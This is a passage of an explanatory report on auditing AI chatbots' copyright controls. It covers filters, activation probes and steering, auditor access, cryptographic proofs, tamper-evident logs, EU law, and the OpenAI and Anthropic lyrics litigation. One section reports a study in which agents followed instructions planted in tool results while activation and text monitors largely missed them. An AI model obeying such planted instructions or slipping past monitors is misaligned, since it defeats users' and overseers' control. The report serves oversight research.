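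### What each kind of access can verify

An outsider can supply the text that an output filter checks, but not the activations that a probe measures, because those exist only while the company's model is running. Pasting the lyrics into the chatbot is a poor substitute, because the model then processes them as input instead of generating them, and its activations may differ. Steering produces no allow-or-block decision to check. Without internal access, an outsider can judge a probe or steering only by the chatbot's final behaviour.

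The table shows what each kind of access adds. In the last two rows, the auditor also has the control's own files, such as the probe's weights or the steering vector.

| Access | Output filter | Probe | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public chatbot | Whether lyrics reach users, but not whether the filter made the difference | Whether lyrics reach users, but not whether a probe exists | Whether lyrics reach users, but not what the model would have written without steering |
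| The filter alone | Which texts it blocks, and its error rates on texts the auditor chooses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Logs with replies | Whether the filter ran on each reply, and whether its verdicts were right | How well the recorded scores match the content of the replies | When and how strongly the control acted, if the company recorded this |
| Activations | Nothing more | Whether the recorded scores are correct, and what another threshold would have done | How far steering moved each activation, if the company saved both versions |
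| Full model weights | How often the model writes lyrics that the filter has to catch | Error rates on new prompts, including copies the probe misses | What steering prevents and what it damages, from runs with and without it |

An auditor can learn most of what matters about a filter from the second row, but needs the last row for the equivalent facts about steering.

Public queries at least test the product people use. A filter that an auditor tests separately may differ from the one in service because of what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "configuration drift". Even if a company leaves its model unchanged, it can change what users get by relaxing a threshold, swapping a classifier or sending some users to another model.

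The weakness of queries is the number required. Suppose a tester makes n independent requests and never gets the lyrics. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean replies, the failure rate for such requests could still be 1%. To show that it is below 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 clean replies, and the company may limit how many requests an account can make.

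### Filters without a door, and models without walls

Filters are easier to test only if outsiders can reach them. Microsoft provides a test page, but many companies run their filters only inside their own service, where a publisher sees only the reply or refusal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels. It classes seeing a safety classifier's responses as grey-box access, along with seeing some of the model's activations. Testing the classifier directly, separately from the model, counts as white-box access. A publisher may therefore have to negotiate as hard for access to the filter as for access to the probe, though the company risks less by agreeing to share the filter because it can do so without exposing the model.

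Charnock and colleagues include the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off in black-box access. A similar switch would help auditors test activation controls. Suppose an auditor sends 2,000 requests with activation steering off and gets lyrics in 60 replies, then sends them again with steering on and gets lyrics in six. Steering has prevented about 90% of the copying, and the auditor can compare ordinary replies from the two runs to check whether it made them worse. The auditor needs an interface with a switch and the company's assurance that the switch changes nothing else, but doesn't need access to weights or activations.

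Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its activations, which is why researchers could test SCOPE and Gated Subspace Steering against copying. But the download might not include the probe or steering vector that a company uses in its own chatbot, and whoever downloads the model can run it without them. Outsiders can therefore use open weights to test whether a method works, but they can't tell from the weights whether a particular company uses it.

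### A precedent for tests from outside

Researchers have tested websites' copyright enforcement in much the same way. In 2013, Perel and Elkin-Koren uploaded specially made clips to Israeli websites and followed them from upload through complaint and removal (*Black Box Tinkering*, 2017). The clips had matched controls. For example, one clip combined harmless footage with copyrighted music, and another contained only the footage. If a site removed only the first, the music was probably the reason.

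Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, an entry in a database of copyright research, gives these results:

- A quarter of the video sites and 10% of the image sites filtered material at upload.
- After a complaint, half of the video sites removed the infringing material, but only 12.5% of the image sites did.
- All of the video sites told the uploader about a removal, compared with 11% of the image sites.

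Some sites also removed non-infringing material after receiving a complaint about it. The blog IPKat (2017), which covered a talk by Perel, describes the set of uploads as small. The percentages are therefore rough (12.5% could be one site in eight), and they are too old to describe today's websites. They do show that outsiders could find large differences between the sites without the sites' help.

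Experiments of this kind also let testers count the lawful works that filters block at upload, because the testers made the clips and know which ones are missing. *Fair Use by Design* (Elkin-Koren, 2017) explains that someone who studies only what is online can't count these works, because they never appear there.

This advantage only partly carries over to chatbots, because the tester chooses the prompt but not the text that reaches the filter. A publisher that wants to repeat the Israeli experiment properly would need access to the filter itself to submit matched pairs of texts.

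Tests like this can also put the tester at legal risk. The Israeli researchers had approval from a university ethics committee and told the sites about the experiment afterwards. But Perel warned that such testing may break a site's terms of use and possibly American law against computer intrusion, and called for a legal safe harbour for research. A researcher who sends a chatbot 30,000 requests for protected lyrics might have similar worries.

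### How much access auditors get

As far as the public knew in 2024, outside audits of leading proprietary models had mostly involved sending prompts and reading replies. Casper and colleagues argued that year that such black-box access was insufficient. They objected, among other things, that a company that knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault. In a copyright audit, for example, a company that knew which 50 songs the auditor would request could block those titles.

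*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later that year, defends black-box tests as evidence of how a system behaves and argues that they create less risk of leaks than deeper access. This defence works well for copyright, where the harm is the reply itself. A publisher that has received its lyrics from the chatbot can prove it without inspecting activations, though deeper access matters more when the chatbot refuses to provide them.

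Access had improved only a little by the end of 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users, and that few assessments examined safeguards. It proposes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors work for a few weeks or months and can switch off safety classifiers, but otherwise rely largely on what the company tells them. The paper estimates that this would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, which might cost $1 million or more, auditors can remove and examine every safeguard, interview staff, and check that the model they tested is the one in use. The two highest levels require full access and continuous monitoring, and would cost several million dollars a year. The paper judged one very difficult at the time and the other infeasible.

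These estimates are for audits of a whole company's safety practices, so an audit of one lyrics filter should cost far less. An independent songwriter still couldn't afford one, and the most likely customers are regulators, large publishers and AI companies.

Outside evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With so little time, evaluators mostly rely on existing tests and can't design new ones or repeat those that fail.

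Charnock and colleagues also describe three levels of detail that a company might give evaluators about its safeguards. The minimum is a list of them. The middle level adds thresholds, measured accuracy and the structure of the filters, and the fullest level includes direct access to the classifiers. Their proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, but a publisher could use the same scale. It would learn almost nothing from a list that includes "copyright filter" and much more from thresholds and measured error rates. Disclosing those figures would give rivals little to copy.

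### What European regulators can demand

In all these examples, auditors depend on the company's consent. Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, however, the European Commission can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers face fines for not responding or for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

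If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

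Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, such access can include model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the provider from seeing which songs the Commission requested and fixing only those.

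These powers suit activation controls better than many output filters. An auditor who can inspect and modify the system's state can read a probe's inputs or run the model with steering off. The powers probably also cover a filter that the provider runs on the same infrastructure. But Article 92 concerns general-purpose models and their providers. If another company builds a product on the model and adds its own lyrics filter, that filter isn't part of the provider's model, and the Commission would have difficulty inspecting it under Article 92. The regulator would then have better access to the control inside the model than to the one outside it, which is the reverse of the usual position.

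These powers cover copyright, because Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But the AI Office would check compliance with the Act, not decide whether a particular reply infringed the publisher's rights. A publisher can send its evidence to the Commission but can't order an evaluation.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against providers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how it will use this power. The regulation also requires the Commission's experts to keep information confidential, so a publisher might learn the conclusion of an evaluation without seeing the evidence.

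The Digital Services Act has been in force for longer, but its strongest inspection powers apply only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. Article 37 requires these services to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. Article 40 allows regulators to ask for data and for explanations of how a service's algorithms work, and allows approved researchers to obtain non-public data to study systemic risks.

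Both articles have been used. The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The articles cover a chatbot only if it is, or belongs to, a designated service. Auditors also check compliance with the Act's duties, which is much broader than checking whether a filter stops a given song. Audits, like the Act's database of moderation decisions, can more easily reveal problems across a whole service than settle one publisher's complaint.

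### Trade secrets and evasion

A company that refuses access usually says that disclosure would give its work to competitors or help people evade the control. Courts have taken the first argument seriously. When the media company Viacom sued YouTube for copyright infringement, the court refused to make YouTube hand over its source code. Perel and Elkin-Koren discuss this ruling as one of the limits on transparency.

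The argument is stronger for activation controls than for filters. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's size and structure from its output token probabilities. They warn that such reconstruction is easier with access to activations and to gradients (numbers that show how changes inside the model would affect its output). Submitting texts to a separate lyrics filter carries no comparable risk for the main model.

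The second argument applies to both kinds of control, since knowing in detail how a control works can help people get around it. That is a good reason not to publish every detail, but a weak one for refusing an auditor bound to secrecy. A company also has an interest in hiding a control that works badly, so someone else has to check whether the secrecy is justified. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do.

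Confidential review is the most practical option. Casper and colleagues describe several forms of it. In one, the auditor works at the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency works similarly, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. In another, the auditor can run almost any test on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

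The company can also give the auditor a mock model. To check a lyrics probe, the auditor would write the test on the mock model, then send the finished program to the company, which would run it on the real model and return the scores. The auditor never handles the real weights, but has to trust the company to run the program honestly. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be less likely to carry secrets to competitors than the company's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

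With confidential review, the publisher still has to trust the auditor. Secure hardware reduces how much the auditor and the company need to trust each other. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The company loads its model or filter, the auditor loads the test songs, and only the agreed results come out. The hardware can also issue a signed statement that identifies the program it ran. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. A practical drawback, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

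### Proof that a control ran

Cryptography could let a company prove that it ran a certain control without showing anyone the control. The tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a calculation was done correctly while keeping chosen parts of it secret. For the publisher's song, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company publishes a *commitment* to its filter, a short code computed from the filter's files. If the company later changes the files, they no longer match the code.
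2. When the chatbot produces a reply, the company runs the filter and computes a proof that the committed filter gave this verdict on this text.
3. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, without seeing the filter.

For a probe, the proof has to cover the model's own computation up to the layer the probe reads, as well as the score. In the earlier example, the activation was (2, 1) and the score was 0.73. The company can prove that its committed weights turn (2, 1) into 0.73, but this doesn't show that (2, 1) came from the conversation in question. It could have come from a harmless conversation about recipes.

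That makes the proof require far more computation. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000 operations. If the probe sits halfway through a model with eight billion parameters, the model needs about eight billion operations per token to produce the activation, roughly a million times as many. A proof that steering shaped a reply would have to cover every layer and every token. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. It would be much more realistic to start with a list filter or a small text classifier.

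Even a perfect proof shows only that the stated control ran. A filter with an empty blocklist would pass, and so would a probe with a threshold too high to trigger. If the company chooses which replies to prove, it can leave out those that skipped the filter. The auditor also has to confirm that the text in the proof is the text the user received. The same limits apply to a signed statement from a secure enclave.

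The proof is much more useful when combined with an ordinary test. An auditor could first test the committed filter confidentially on songs whose copyright status is known, and publish the filter's error rates with the commitment. If every later reply came with a proof for the same commitment, the publisher would know that the company was still using the filter the auditor had tested. Whenever the company updated its list, the commitment would change, and the auditor would have to retest the filter.

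## What is recorded when a control fails

Proof that a control ran is little help if the control made the wrong decision. When a publisher finds its lyrics in a chatbot's reply, or a critic can't get the chatbot to quote even one line, the company has to work out what happened from whatever records it saved at the time.

### Three kinds of failure

A control can block a harmless reply, let a violation through, or silently stop working while the chatbot keeps running. The table lists the records the company can have in each case.

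| Failure | Output filter | Probe | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful block | The withheld reply, the verdict and, for a list, the matching entry | A high score and the reply up to the point where the system stopped it | No block, only an altered reply that looks like any other |
| Missed violation | The lyrics, with a verdict that let them pass | The lyrics, with a low score | The lyrics, perhaps with a note of how strongly the control acted |
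| Silent stop | Missing verdicts or error messages | Missing scores, or scores that look normal but mean nothing | Ordinary replies from an unsteered model |

Wrongful blocks are the easiest failures to notice because the user sees a refusal. An output filter that checks finished replies leaves good evidence because the company can save and read them. But if a probe stops the model after six words of a song, nobody knows whether the model was about to recite the rest or discuss the line.

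A violation that the controls miss looks like any other conversation in the log until somebody complains. If the complaint is about song lyrics, for example, the company can run the saved reply through the output filter again and may find that the song was never on the filter's blocklist. If the control was a probe that reads the model's activations, a low score confirms that the probe missed the lyrics but doesn't explain why.

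Failures that produce no error can last the longest. When Microsoft's filtering service lets a reply through unchecked, it returns an error message, which leaves a record if the customer's software saves the message. An activation probe may give no error and keep producing plausible scores after an engineer has connected it to the wrong layer or the company has changed the model.

A drop in the number of blocked replies can be a sign that a filter has failed. If a lyrics filter normally blocks five replies a day, and the blocks are independent, the chance of a day with none is e^(−5), or 0.7%, so an engineer should look into such a day. But if the filter normally blocks one reply every two days, the chance of seeing no blocks falls to 5% only after six days. Sending a few known songs through the whole system every hour would reveal the fault much sooner. This test also works for steering,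 which produces no blocks to count.

### The fields of a useful record

Suppose the chatbot refuses to quote a line of the publisher's song in a review. A record that lets someone else judge the decision needs at least these fields:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 1, 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Which settings applied |
| Model and control versions | Model 4.1, filter 12, song list of November 28 | What to run again |
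| Input | The request, earlier messages and the company's hidden instructions | Whether the user supplied the lyrics |
| Candidate output | The reply before the control acted | Whether it contained the song |
| Score | 14 matching words | How close the decision was |
| Threshold | 11 words | Whether a different limit would have changed it |
| Rule or matched work | The song's title and owner | Whose claim the critic has to dispute |
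| Action | Blocked | What the user received |
| Reviewer | None yet | Whether a person has checked the decision |

A failure record for a probe can include the score and threshold but not the matched work. Steering has no candidate output to save. For a cascade, the record needs a separate score and threshold for each stage.

The company also has to keep records of replies that passed. If it logs only blocked replies, it will have detailed records of false alarms but no record of the lyrics that got through.

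### Logs that are hard to alter

A company facing a lawsuit has a reason to improve its records afterwards. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log in which later changes are detectable. It uses a *hash*, here a short code computed from a text, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The log works as follows:

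1. The software writes an entry for an event, such as a filter blocking a reply.
2. It adds the hash of the previous entry. The first entry, which has no predecessor, uses a fixed word instead.
3. It computes a hash of the new entry, including the hash it has just added, and stores the result.

If someone changes a score in the log from 0.93 to 0.43, the entry no longer matches its hash. Recomputing that hash breaks the link to the next entry, so an auditor can find the change by recalculating the hashes from the first entry.

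However, someone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes verification. To prevent this, the company has to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services and a ledger run by a neutral party as options. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

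The proposed log covers people's decisions as well as what the software did. It records approvals, waivers of normal rules and changes to the chatbot's settings, and names the person responsible for each. If someone had raised the lyrics filter's limit from 11 to 40 words one week before the publisher's complaint, the log would contain the change and the name of whoever approved it, which a log of individual chats would omit.

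The standard fields include the time, the model and the person or system that acted, but there are no separate fields for a score, a threshold or a matched work. A company would have to define those itself within a general field for details. The researchers built a small working version in Python but didn't test it on a large chatbot's traffic. They acknowledge that continuous use can generate millions of records.

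One proposal for protecting users' privacy is to log hashes and redacted summaries, and keep the full text in a separate store under stricter access rules. A hash can confirm that a reply the publisher saved is the one the chatbot sent, provided the copy is exact. It can't help find other replies that contain the song, because changing even one comma produces an unrelated hash. If the company deletes the text and keeps only the hashes, it can verify replies submitted with complaints but can't search for violations that nobody reported.

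### Saving activations or computing them again

Text is cheap to store and activations are not. In a model whose activations have 8,192 numbers, with 2 bytes for each number, one token at one layer takes

8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes

or about 16 KB. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes about 16 MB at a single layer, while its text takes 4 or 5 KB. For a million such conversations, the text fits in about 5 GB, but the activations need 16 TB for one layer and 1.3 million GB for all 80 layers of a model such as Llama-3.3-70B.

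Storing a model's activations is a much bigger problem than collecting them. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) captured activations from one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model without measurably delaying single requests, but the captured data took up 4 to 41 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte).

A company can save the probe's scores instead. At 2 bytes per token, they add only 2 KB to the 1,000-token conversation. The company can use these scores to test a different threshold later, but not a different probe. A log of where steering acted, and how strongly, takes equally little space.

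The company can also save only the text and recompute the activations when it needs them. The model reads the saved tokens instead of choosing new ones, so the randomness that makes two chats differ doesn't affect the replay. The company needs the complete input, including its own hidden instructions and any documents the chatbot looked up. If steering was on during the original conversation, it must also be on for the replay. Replaying with steering off gives the activations of an unsteered model reading the steered reply, but doesn't show what an unsteered model would have written.

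Replaying a saved chat to recompute its activations requires the same weights. If the company has deleted a retired model's files, nobody can recompute the activations, and a newer model's activations are no substitute. A company that relies on replay should keep old models and probes for as long as it keeps the chats.

Replaying a request with the same weights may produce slightly different numbers, because computers round after each step and the result can depend on the order of additions. With four digits of precision, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1,000. If the machine adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, the total rounds to 1,001. Different chips, or the same chip handling a different number of requests at once, may add in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but a reply that originally scored 0.601 against a threshold of 0.600 might score 0.599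 in the replay. The original score is therefore worth saving even when a company can recompute it.

Output filters avoid most of this trouble because the company only has to keep the filter's files and doesn't need the chatbot's model. Rounding can still affect a neural filter.

### Good scores and useless alarms

Saved scores can look excellent even when the alarms based on them are useless. Gao's clearest example comes from a test of software agents, language models that carry out tasks with outside tools. In each case, a tool's result contained a planted instruction, and a probe was used to predict whether the agent would follow it. The agent tried each case ten times.

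The probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. Gao then used a threshold, fixed before the test, meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instruction at least once.

For example, suppose a probe scores 100 harmless replies and some replies with lyrics. Eight of the harmless replies, perhaps original songs, score higher than every reply with lyrics, and the other 92 score lower than all of them. A reply with lyrics then outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms has to be higher than the score of every reply with lyrics, so the probe catches none of them.

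Gao's result is weaker than it sounds. The study had set a minimum of 40 cases in which the model followed the instruction, but it had only 38, so Gao labels the test insufficient. Detecting none of the 38 is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%. The AUROC is for single attempts, while the detection rate is for groups of ten. The study's main probe, measured on whole groups, had an AUROC of only 0.80 and detected two of the 38.

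A text-based monitor that read the same visible history, with help from a larger language model, also caught two of 38 at the 5% setting. When Gao raised the false-alarm limit to 10%, false alarms rose to 18.7% for the main probe and 20% for the text monitor. The thresholds had kept false alarms within the limit on the cases used to set them, but not on new ones. In two other tests, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% and from 61% to 72%. Activation monitors can therefore be useful, but a high AUROC doesn't show that a particular monitor is.

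The number of checks also matters. If a control makes a false alarm in 5% of checks and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401

or 40.1%. A chatbot that scans a long reply in ten pieces could interrupt two in five harmless replies while its engineers report an error rate of 5%. Independence is a simplification, and the true figure can be anywhere between 5% and 50%, depending on how far the errors coincide. A log should therefore let an auditor group the checks by reply and by conversation.

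A company also needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Suppose it puts the threshold at the highest score among n harmless replies. The threshold is too low only if all n happen to score below the point that 5% of harmless replies exceed, and the chance of that is 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

So certifying the threshold takes 59 independent harmless cases. For a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the rate Anthropic reported for refusals, the same formula requires about 6,000. The cases have to resemble the company's traffic and be independent of each other, so 59 versions of one question about the same song don't count as 59 cases. A certified threshold also doesn't guarantee that the control will catch any lyrics.

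Another of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases, too few to certify any threshold. The system was designed to raise no alarms in that situation, so its false-alarm rate was zero. Gao refuses to count this as a success, though it would look like a perfect result on a company's dashboard.

All three lessons apply to text classifiers and policy-reading models, and the last two also apply to lists. Small error rates add up over a long reply, as with the Bloom filter's false hits. An outsider could check a text filter's results more fully than an activation control's. Gao's published files let others recompute the reported rates from saved scores, but not the activations behind those scores. With a text filter, saved replies would be enough to recompute the scores too.

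### What Europe's AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logs and incidents cover few copyright failures. Most of these rules apply to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Ojewale and colleagues explain this requirement as a way for regulators to verify that a system worked as intended.

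Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties, most of which were due to start in August of that year:

| Duty | Who has it | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, for logs they control | The same dates |
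| Report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice the same dates, because the duty depends on the high-risk category |
| Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 |

Under Article 73, a provider normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. For the largest general-purpose models, Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay".

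A chatbot that answers questions about music is not normally a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, so the Act doesn't require its operator to log what the lyrics filter did. The company behind the underlying model may have to report serious incidents. These are mainly deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and disrupted infrastructure, but they also include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, so a publisher could try to argue that large-scale copying qualifies, but the argument would be very weak if the chatbot had reproduced only one song.

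Copyright owners in the United States generally have three years to sue, so a company that kept logs for only six months, the European minimum, could have deleted the relevant ones long before it received a complaint.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The copyright case against OpenAI is the best public example of what a court wants when ordinary records are the main evidence. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers needed records of ChatGPT's responses to users to find out how often it had reproduced their articles.

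On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, all ChatGPT output logs that it "would otherwise" have deleted from then on (quoted in a later motion by the News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI had told the court in January that it had no existing way to keep only conversations that referred to the publishers' content. The order therefore covered everyone's chats, including those that users had chosen to delete, and OpenAI publicly objected on privacy grounds. Saving a match result for each reply might have allowed a narrower order, but that order would have left out any copying the matching missed.

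The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and the two sides settled on OpenAI's offer of 20 million. By the sample-size formula from the Anthropic case, 20 million conversations are enough to estimate the rate of an event that happens about once in 200,000 conversations, with a relative margin of error of 20%. A sample of 120 million would give the same precision for an event six times rarer.

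OpenAI then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) also warned that removing personal details from 20 million records was technically complicated, and that handing them over before it had finished would greatly increase the privacy risk. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* that conversations without the publishers' works matter too, because they bear on whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. They are also needed to calculate how often copying occurs, which a collection of only suspected copies can't show.

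Stein agreed that users had a privacy interest but found that Wang had weighed it properly. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he cited three protections: the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details, and an existing court order restricting how the parties may use the material.

OpenAI used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions in the logs it delivered in December 2025. Wang mentioned 15.4 million logs at a hearing, which would mean an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log, and called the data "unusable". Redaction protects users by removing names, but it can also remove evidence of copying if it covers passages of the replies.

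In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit, some of them after the preservation order, and compressed tens of billions more into a form that nobody could search. They also say it replaced over a million of the selected logs because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. Gaps concentrated in one kind of conversation can make the results wrong however large the sample is, though random gaps would do little harm to a sample of 20 million.

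This is one side's account, with many passages blacked out. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

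*Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* (Moreno, 2026) reports that, in the same dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI to answer questions about a project that the publishers describe as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs. The publishers say that OpenAI already had 78 million conversations without identifying details while it was telling the court how hard the logs would be to search. OpenAI replied that these came from the same pool of conversations as the 20 million. Either way, a company that builds a copyright filter can expect a court to ask about its test data.

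In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She left her detailed reasons for a later opinion, but the publishers probably wanted these logs because a working filter keeps copied passages out of the replies users receive. Unless the company saves what the filter blocked, only older logs can show how often the model itself produced those passages.

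The reported orders cover prompts and replies, not activations or probe scores. If OpenAI had relied on steering instead of a filter, there would be no blocked replies to save, so logs from before and after the steering began would be even more important.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the request for sanctions. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works and that, in early November 2026, they were waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which would settle issues without a trial.

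## How a control is changed after a rights holder complains

A publisher whose lyrics got through wants to know what the company will change. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, a court order has governed the answer since January 2, 2025. Judge Eumi Lee signed it after the two sides had agreed on its terms. Under the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic has three duties:

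1. It keeps its existing guardrails on current models and products.
2. It applies guardrails "on text input and output" to new models and products, in a manner consistent with the existing ones.
3. When the publishers report in writing that the guardrails aren't working, it responds "expeditiously", investigates, and sends a detailed written answer. The answer says when and how Anthropic will address the problem, or that it won't.

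The publishers can also ask the court to step in quickly. Their lawsuit listed 500 songs, but they can send notices about any lyrics they own or control, and they say they have rights in millions of compositions. The procedure lasts only as long as the lawsuit. Universal describes the agreement as "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the publishers' claims about Claude's output (Music Business Worldwide, *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved ‘guardrails’ in Anthropic AI dispute*), but under the agreement's terms it is not an admission of fault.

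The court order lets Anthropic change how its guardrails work, provided the change doesn't "materially diminish" their efficacy. It doesn't specify a mechanism, test or error rate. The description of the guardrails was blacked out in the public court papers, as the law firm Pillsbury (2024) noted.

Without an agreed test, it is hard to judge whether an update worked. Suppose a chatbot prints protected lyrics in 6 of 1,000 test requests before an update and in 9 of 1,000 after it. If the update had made no difference, the new version would still produce at least 9 of the 15 failures about 30% of the time. With 60 and 90 failures in 10,000 requests each, the chance of a gap at least that large is below 1%. The overall failure rate can also fall while the chatbot prints one song's lyrics more often.

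According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the publishers say that Anthropic added the guardrails only after the lawsuit, while Anthropic says it had long used them and later made them stronger. The order's baseline is the guardrails in place when the parties signed, at the end of 2024. Unless somebody measured those guardrails then or kept a working copy, it would be hard to prove that today's are weaker.

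### One complaint, four possible changes

Suppose the publisher sends the company the song's title, evidence that it owns the rights, the prompt, the date and a saved reply with nearly all the lyrics. The company checks its records and confirms that the reply is genuine. It could then make any of four changes. The times below are rough estimates that include testing and assume the company already has the tools and staff.

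| Response | What changes | Estimated time | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the song to a match list | The filter's list | Hours to days | Remove the entry |
| Revise a policy or text classifier | A written rule, or the classifier's weights | Days for a rule, weeks for a classifier | Restore the earlier version |
| Retrain a probe or clamp new features | The probe's weights, or the list of features | Weeks | Restore the earlier version, if the model is still the same |
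| Unlearn the song | The model's own weights | Weeks to months | Restore the old model, which also undoes later changes |

The company first checks who owns the song and gets an accurate copy of the lyrics, along with any official translations. It adds these to the filter's match list, runs the saved reply through the filter again, and sends the original request to the chatbot many times. It also has to check that the filter still allows lawful text. If the song sets an old poem to music, the filter will block the poem too unless the company leaves those lines off the list.

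Adding one song hardly affects the error rate of a Bloom filter, but a long series of complaints can. The filter described earlier, with 10 bits per entry and 7 hash functions, has a false-hit rate of about 0.8% per sequence. If the list doubles and the row of bits doesn't grow, there are only 5 bits per entry, and the rate becomes

(1 − e^(−7/5))^7 ≈ 0.14

or 14%. Removing a song is also harder than adding one. Several songs can share a bit, so setting the removed song's bits back to 0 could unblock parts of others. The company has to rebuild the filter from its records, or use a variant that stores counts instead of single bits.

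The publisher can get better proof of this change than of the other three, because it can test the filter directly as well as through the chatbot.

**The policy or text classifier.** If the song was already on the list but the filter let a translation through, the company might add the words "in the original or in translation" to its written rule. Because that edit affects every song on the list, the company should rerun a large set of saved cases and review each verdict that changed. Suppose 12 of 1,000 verdicts change, with nine now right and three now wrong. Overall accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points, but that figure doesn't show the three new mistakes, which somebody should read.

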